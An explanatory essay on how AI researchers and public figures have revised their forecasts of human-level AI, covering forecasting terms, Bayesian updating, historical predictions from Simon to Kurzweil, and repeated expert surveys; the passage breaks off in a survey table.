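# How Experts and Public Intellectuals Have Revised Their Predictions About AI, and Why

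## Ways a prediction can change, and what a well-reasoned change looks like

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will reach some level of ability, and of how much good or harm will follow. Computer scientists began making them in the 1950s. Writers, company heads and professional forecasters have since joined in, and many of these people have revised their predictions, some several times. In recent years most revisions have moved the expected dates earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that over five years expert forecasts had moved from the middle of the century toward the near term. The shift appeared in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

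A predicted date can change without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered, because the question changed, or because time passed. When someone does change their mind, a new employer may have influenced them more than a new research result. Telling these cases apart takes some vocabulary and a little probability theory.

### The terms

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as "even odds of human-level AI by 2040."

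The level forecasters name most often is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people. Definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work, across many fields. A program that can only play chess would not meet that definition, even if it beat every living player.

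Surveys of researchers use two stricter terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave aside work such as jury service, where being human is the point. HLMI would therefore have arrived once machines could do all other tasks, from wiring a house to proving a theorem, better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody used them. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when every occupation could be fully automated. If surgery alone still needed a person, FAOL would not have arrived.

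A forecaster's *median year* is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. The *modal year* is the single most likely year. If someone gives 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 5% to each of the thirteen years after that, their modal year is 2028 and their median is 2032. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, named for its modal year. Some months later several newspapers confused the two measures, comparing that mode with new medians and reporting a delay. The group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, compares medians with medians and shows that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

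*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is discussed below, put it at 5% in 2021. His figure covered only catastrophes by 2070 from AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Two people's numbers are comparable only if they cover the same event and deadline.

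The last term, *time horizon*, is a measurement that forecasters often cite when they revise their predictions. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% where stated. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster than the expert. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Long horizons are even harder to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable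 with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Four things that look like a change of mind

A *within-person change* is an actual revision, in which the same person answers the same question differently. Good records of it are scarce because most surveys draw new people each time. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed researchers in 2019 who had answered a 2016 survey, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined median for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could be due to chance.

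A *composition effect* is a change in a group's average that comes from different people answering. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for HLMI in Grace and colleagues' surveys moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many respondents. Grace and colleagues checked whether the added venues had shifted the results and found no notable effect. The change in respondents could have mattered because those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If their share of a sample rose from 30% to 50%, a simple average would move about two years earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

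A *new definition* can move a date much further than that. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for HLMI, a machine that can do every task, and 2116 for FAOL, a machine that can do every job, though the two ought to be close. A researcher who gave the first date at one conference and the second at another would seem to have moved their forecast back by about seventy years. In a 2016 study of timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser showed how much such definitions can vary. One could require median-worker performance in 95% of occupations at up to 10,000 times the human cost, while another could require it in 70% of occupations at human cost. Few forecasters specified these details, so their dates may refer to "radically different things".

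A change in the question can also hide a change in opinion. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed new respondents, whose median was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 group. But the 2019 question asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which is an easier target than the 2016 question's every task. A nearly unchanged date for an easier target may well mean that opinion had shifted toward later dates, as it did among the 49.

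People sometimes disagree only about what a word means. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in the resulting dispute largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Someone who switches sides in such a dispute has changed their definition of the term and may have learned nothing new about machines.

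The *passage of time* is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year, and never learns anything that changes this estimate. The chance that AGI is still absent after *t* years is 0.96^*t*, which falls to one half when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.96, or about 17 years. In 2026 the forecaster's median is 2043. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, the same belief gives a median of 2053. The median is always 17 years away, so a receding date need not be an error.

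Muehlhauser judged by eye from a chart of published predictions that the median forecast had receded by about one year per calendar year. Medians would recede at that rate if forecasters assumed the technology had the same chance of arriving every year. He had a less flattering explanation in mind, which was that people with no idea when a technology will come name a date 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later overconfident. The drift alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A date that moves closer is more informative, because uneventful waiting can only push a median later. A jump like the one from 2060 to 2047 must therefore have some other cause.

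### What evidence should do to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a certain professional examination next year. Before that, the system sits a mock paper. The forecaster thinks that a system bound to pass would do well on the mock 80% of the time, and one bound to fail would do well 20% of the time. Now picture 100 such cases. In 30 the system goes on to pass, and 24 of those follow a good mock. In 70 it fails, and 14 of those follow a good mock. Of the 38 good mocks, then, 24 lead to a pass, so a good mock should raise the forecast from 30% to 24/38, or 63%. A bad mock should lower it to 6/62, about 10%. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

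P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Before the mock, the forecaster gives a good result a probability of 0.38 and a bad one 0.62. Weighting the two possible revisions by those chances gives 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, which comes back to 0.30. The average of a reasoner's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, always equals the present probability, because a forecaster who expected to be at 40% next month, on average, would already have grounds for saying 40% today. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a *martingale*.

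Carlsmith shows that a careful reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, though people often assume otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure of an election result and about to read it in the newspaper should be 99% confident that their probability will go up. But it would rise by only one point, while the unlikely fall would be 99 points, so the two balance. A careful reasoner should not expect their probability to rise or fall *on average*, so they should give no more than a 1-in-*x* chance that it will one day multiply by *x*. For example, they should give at most a 50% chance that it will double and a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

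Carlsmith applied this to AI risk because he had noticed people becoming much more worried with each new model, including people who had fully expected the models to improve. If they expected the improvement, their estimates should already have reflected it. His own 5% estimate had the same problem. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070, which implied that, faced with such systems, he would put the danger at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that. Soon after publishing the estimate, he more than doubled it, a change that by his own rule he should have considered less than 50% likely beforehand.

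A forecaster can reasonably grow steadily more worried. Carlsmith credits this example to Katja Grace, who also led the surveys. A boat is going down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign halfway there will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being deadly. The passengers' risk of death is 8% now, and they should expect that it will most likely rise to 10% when no sign appears. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and disaster unlikely is in a similar position, and should expect to worry somewhat more as AGI approaches. But the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% has either learned something else or had the wrong estimate before.

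In the second case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and adopting the better number. People do not have a complete set of expectations about their future opinions, and loyalty to an old estimate is no reason to keep it. This seems right, and it limits what the martingale property can prove. A large, predictable revision is a sign that the earlier estimate was careless, but the later one may be no better.

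The property holds for the probability of a fixed event but not for a median date. In 2026, the forecaster with a constant 4% annual chance gives AGI by 2050 a 62% chance. If AGI has not come by 2036, that figure will be 44%. There is a 34% chance that AGI will have come by then, which would make the figure 100%, so the weighted average is still 62%. The same forecaster's median date in 2026 is 2043. By 2036, either the median will have moved to 2053 or AGI will have arrived, typically around 2031. The weighted average of those dates is between 2045 and 2046, so the forecaster can expect the median to move later even while reasoning well.

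### A test for too much or too little movement

Nobody knows the correct response to each piece of news about AI, but *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of how people revise probabilities that doesn't require knowing it. The test measures *belief movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so total expected movement is *p*(1 − *p*) at the starting value of *p*.

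Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.30, then 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70, and then it happens, which makes the last value 1.00. The changes are 0.20, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, and their squares add up to a movement of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.23. The starting uncertainty was 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which is how much a perfect reasoner would move on average. This forecaster moved slightly more.

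The proof takes one line of algebra, which Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper sets out. If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster knows *p* today, and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero by the martingale property, so the right-hand side averages to zero at every step.

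Because the rule holds only on average, one series of predictions cannot show that someone reasons badly. Suppose a person correctly works out the chance of two heads from two coin tosses. The starting value is 25%, so expected movement is 3/16. If the first toss is a head, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, and movement is 5/16. If it is a tail, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. Movement is well above or well below the average depending on the coins, even though the person reasons correctly in both cases.

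Augenblick and Rabin can reject a single series of forecasts as irrational with 95% confidence only if its movement, the sum of its squared changes, is above 2.69. This threshold applies when the series starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled. A forecaster could exceed it by going from 50% to 90% and then swinging between 90% and 10% four times. Too little movement is never enough to reject a single series, because rational forecasts sometimes change slowly. If a politician can lose only by committing a gaffe, and each day passes without one, the forecast chance of victory should rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero.

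The test works on many forecasts pooled together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, and the same people moved too much on question after question. Using later experiments and market data, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that carries over to AI, forecasters would probably make too much of a minor model release and too little of a major one.

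The test is also harder to apply to timelines because it needs probabilities. A series of expected values, such as a forecaster's average arrival date restated each year, can move by any amount and still fit some rational process, because there is no fixed scale for judging whether a move is large. To apply the test to people who publish dates, one first has to infer the probability they gave to a fixed event happening by a fixed deadline.

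### Evidence, company and wording

A forecast may change because of evidence about AI, the influence of other people, or the way the question is framed, and each cause should leave different signs.

A forecaster who changes a prediction because of evidence should do so soon after a finding, in the direction it supports, and be able to say which belief it affects. Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development, gave a good example in November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sharply shortened his timeline because AI was already better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He moved only moderately toward expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does its own research improves at an accelerating rate, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. However, stated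 reasons don't prove what drove a change. Muehlhauser found that when he talked someone out of one part of their argument about timelines, their overall estimate rarely moved, which suggests it had never depended on that part.

Changes caused by social influence should track a person's peers or career, with no new result to explain them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and recalled that this was at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. Such cases are hard to judge, because other people's opinions can be evidence too, and someone who joins an AI company may see systems the public has not. Social pressure can also prevent change. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, tribal loyalty and status do more to stop people revising their views than respect for their own earlier reasoning does.

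Framing effects should not change a forecast between surveys that use the same wording. Grace and colleagues tested for these effects by giving each random half of their sample a different form of the same question, and answers to one form put HLMI twice as far away as answers to the other. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2016 wording exactly when they went back to 49 researchers, so a change in wording does not explain why those researchers' forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift could still be due to chance.

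## Published predictions from the 1950s to 2010

The oldest predictions about AI come from lectures, books and magazine interviews. Most readers know them as single sentences, usually quoted as proof that AI researchers always promise too much. The originals make it clearer what the speaker was predicting. In a few cases, the same person returned to the subject years later.

### Simon's four predictions

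In a talk to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. Simon had worked out the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

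Simon had little evidence for his predictions. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), one program could find proofs in logic, another had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a third played a fair game of checkers. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs.

Over the next year he grew more confident. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program, and in 1958 they announced that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was still needed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the program played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games, and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960.

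The ten years ended in 1967 with no computer near the championship. In Stewart's *OMNI INTERVIEW* (1994), Simon admitted error only in the chess prediction, which he said was off "by a factor of four". That would move the date from 1967 to 1997, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The corrected date was right, though it was much easier to forecast by 1994. Simon said he had expected far more people to work on computer chess than did, which attributes the delay to other researchers' priorities and not to a flaw in his theory of thinking.

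He held that the other three predictions had come true by 1967. As evidence for the music prediction, he said he had played recordings of the *ILLIAC Suite*, a piece composed with a computer at the University of Illinois, to several professional musicians without telling them what it was, and they found it aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 talk he had already mentioned that the ILLIAC computer composed music and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. By the standard he used in 1994, the prediction was essentially fulfilled when he made it. The original prediction set a higher standard, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in the music.

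It is also hard to find a theorem that fulfilled Simon's prediction. Dreyfus checked one candidate, a supposedly new proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and traced it back to Pappus, around 300 AD. Dörfler (2021), in *What AI Still Can't Do*, scored the four predictions quite differently from Simon, judging that chess took forty years instead of ten and that the rest were "nowhere near". The verdict on the theorem is now out of date because AI has since proved important new ones, but the prediction came true more than half a century late.

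None of this changed Simon's general view. In 1983 he told an interviewer that he saw no discernible limits to what people could program computers to do (Staples, *Computer intelligence*, 1983). In a 1998 email, he called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Hans Berliner, who wrote chess programs at Simon's university, recalled Simon arguing that science needed such predictions because they motivated a field to pursue important goals (Chessprogramming wiki, *Herbert Simon*). If Simon meant the date partly as a challenge to his colleagues, missing it would have given him less reason to change his mind. Berliner's memory is not perfect, however, since he misdated the talk to 1956.

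### Famous sentences in their settings

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online table of forecasts, dates the sentence to 1965. But Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for a second 2016 study, found it in a 1960 essay, so the twenty years ended in 1980, not 1985.

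In the same passage, Simon adds that people would keep many jobs because of comparative advantage. If machines can do bookkeeping a hundred times as cheaply as people, and digging twice as cheaply, then while machines are scarce, a firm gains most by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep rough physical work, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats this principle as the basis of Simon's whole view of the future economy. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That seems half right. HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, and Simon made no such claim about cost. But he did claim that machines would be technically able to do any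 human job by 1980, and they were not.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation from 1967 had passed well before his death in 2016.

Marvin Minsky denied making his most quoted prediction. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and decades later he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context.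 He added that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team never demonstrated the robot for him. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Minsky's actual view in 1970 is harder to establish. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line back only to 1981, and a similar remark by McCarthy to 1977. The denial was prompt and the article was careless, so the *Life* quotation should not count as Minsky's. The sentence he wrote himself in 1967 is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

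### The critics

Others who worked with computers doubted Simon and Minsky from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing AI programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people was a long way off, if it ever came.

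Dreyfus turned such doubts into a systematic argument. He described a recurring pattern in which early, dramatic success gave way to unexpected difficulty. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but five American government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good results. In 1960 Gelernter had written that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, a deadline that had also passed by 1965.

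Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. He argued that a digital computer needs exact definitions in advance, while people leave meanings vague until the situation settles them. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is coming, but a player can't judge those things without knowing which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition of danger plays badly, and a complete definition is circular. He expected computers to manage rote tasks and simple formal problems, but thought everyday language and most of what makes chess hard would need an entirely different kind of machine. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and therefore kept trying for centuries to make gold.

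Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, replied in an angry MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade without asking what a million times the capacity might do. Papert thought an outsider would naturally mistake the field's move from quick demonstrations to slow technical work for stagnation. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play a new one by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs and had made no prediction.

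Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus judged the programs of his time well, but he was wrong to infer from them a limit on all digital computers. Papert's point about capacity has lasted longer. Digital computers now translate well and recognise images, using large networks in which, as Shannon had guessed, single components have no simple, easily described function.

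In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the total reached £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, and the researchers paid. Although he won, he said afterwards that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. Unlike most predictions of the time, the bet had a clear event, a deadline and two named sides.

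In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a critical review of AI to the British research council that funded it. He argued that results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and he blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies as a problem grows. McCarthy answered that Lighthill had considered AI only as automation or as a tool for studying the brain, and had overlooked the study of intelligence as a subject in its own right. The government sided with Lighthill and ended support for AI research at all but two universities, but restored funding in the 1980s.

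### The quiet after 1973

Muehlhauser concluded from histories and original sources that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was about "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One that configured orders for the computer maker DEC was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of those years was mainly commercial. In the collection of published forecasts he examined, he found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

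There is good evidence that researchers stopped naming dates because they had learned something, though embarrassment may also have played a part. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered wondering whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later, he said, the methods behind the simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. McCarthy seems to have changed his forecast for a similar reason. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 he told a reporter that it would take five to 500 years, because the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs.

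Some researchers also worried about the field's reputation. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* magazine that when money was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another disappointment. In 1984 McDermott opened a panel of senior researchers by urging the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent what he called an "AI Winter".

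The same failures taught researchers that the problem was hard and embarrassed them, so the effects of learning and embarrassment are difficult to separate. But a researcher who had only learned that human-level AI was further off could have published a later date or a wider range, as McCarthy did, and most of his colleagues published no new estimate. Learning explains why they no longer expected human-level AI soon, but embarrassment probably better explains why they stopped discussing it. For many researchers, though, there may have been no change. Most early AI papers had never given a date, and many respondents to a 1972 poll already put human-level AI more than fifty years away.

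### The few dates that moved

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made the best early series of forecasts by one person. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. This guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he described a path from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one as capable as a baby Newton, which people could then educate and ask to design something better. He guessed 1978 for the whole sequence. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would be built before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years.

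Good put AI 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970, so his predicted date moved 16 years later in eight years. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of success every year would have moved it by eight. Good had therefore become more pessimistic, unless the slightly different targets of his two predictions explain the gap. Muehlhauser quotes no reason for the change.

Moravec pushed his date back further, by thirty years. In 1988 he gave 2010 as his date, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, and in 1999 he wrote that a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human being would exist by 2040. The early forecast rested on the growth of computing power, while the later one was about a working robot, so part of the difference may reflect the gap between having enough computing power and knowing how to use it. That would still be a lesson learned, since predicting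 a date for AI from computing power assumes that the rest will follow quickly.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has not changed his prediction. His 1999 book predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text cannot tell a machine from a person. He later described this as one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", and he repeated the date in 2024. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 beside his name for 2001, but those were his dates for when computing power would reach certain prices, not when a computer would pass the test. A forecaster may also revise some beliefs while keeping the same date. Someone who keeps the same median for 25 years must either have seen enough progress to make up for the wait or have been very sure of the date to begin with.

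### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

The predictions of a few famous people can't show what AI predictions are like in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger set of 257 statements, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

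Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer where a source reported several. If a person had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without adjustment. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline.

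Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly at forecasting human-level AI. People develop reliable judgement when they get quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen such a forecast come true. Nobody knew, either, how much of the work was "grind", which planners can estimate, and how much was "insight", which they can't. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when that would happen.

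Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Their main finding was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, which would mean that knowing about AI did not help people predict it.

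That finding came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, noticed that the published data had columns for how each person had reached the prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. One column was labelled "expert authority". It covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and, apparently, non-experts who relied on what experts said. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala had reported. The comparison had therefore counted AI researchers who argued from a model as non-experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides, as did the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the "experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

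Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically toward general intelligence, not the rest of the AI field.

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

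The data are sparse, but the groups differ. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave dates much like those of futurists, while the rest of the AI field disagreed far more. The percentages don't show whether the AGI researchers knew more or had joined because they were already optimistic. In every group except "everyone else", predictions still cluster about twenty years after the date they were made. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign of bias, although a constant yearly chance of success would produce the same pattern. Predictions also still vary widely, and old ones still resemble new ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats that resemblance as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events.

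All these figures depend on whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 forecasts by individuals came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the list had ties to those futurists, and searching the machine learning community might have produced quite different dates. AI Impacts estimates that using volunteered public statements instead of surveys makes the median prediction less than a decade too early, and that drawing on groups of optimists makes it about two decades too early.

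Collections of past predictions are even more likely to omit revisions than the predictions themselves. Editors and historians repeat bold predictions for decades, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. A scientist who named a date in 1965 and gave it up in 1975 without publishing the change would appear in these collections only as an optimist.

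## Surveys that asked AI researchers the same questions over time

Unlike collections of published predictions, surveys also ask for dates from people who would never have volunteered one. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. Most are hard to compare because they used different definitions and asked different people. A few repeated questions from earlier surveys, and one surveyed the same people again.

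### Two early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. He asked how many years would pass before a computer showed the intelligence of an adult human. Almost nobody chose five or ten years, and the rest split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

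Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 people replied. The median year for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and the median for a 90% chance was 2075.

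Three years later, the first AI Impacts survey produced a date of 2061. The two results suggest that researchers lost confidence just as neural networks were starting to beat people at recognising images and playing Go. The results differ partly because AI Impacts surveyed different people and asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a much harder target than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Zhang and colleagues saw the same drift across the surveys they collected. Most group forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most had fallen between 2040 and 2070.

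### One questionnaire, four times

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, she and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed nearly identical, apart from additions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate.

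The dates that newspapers quote from these surveys are calculated from three estimates per respondent, such as the years by which the respondent gives HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each respondent's estimates, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers give HLMI by 2050 a 90%, a 60% and a 0% chance, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2050, although two of the three think it will probably come sooner. A few people who consider HLMI very remote can therefore make the group's date later. The curves also eventually rise to 100%, so they misrepresent anyone who thinks HLMI may never come.

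Small differences between surveys mean little, because the result also depends on how the answers are combined. The 2016 answers give 2061 by AI Impacts' current method, which averages the curves, and 2058 by the method Zhang and colleagues prefer, which takes the median of the curves' parameters.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
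| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
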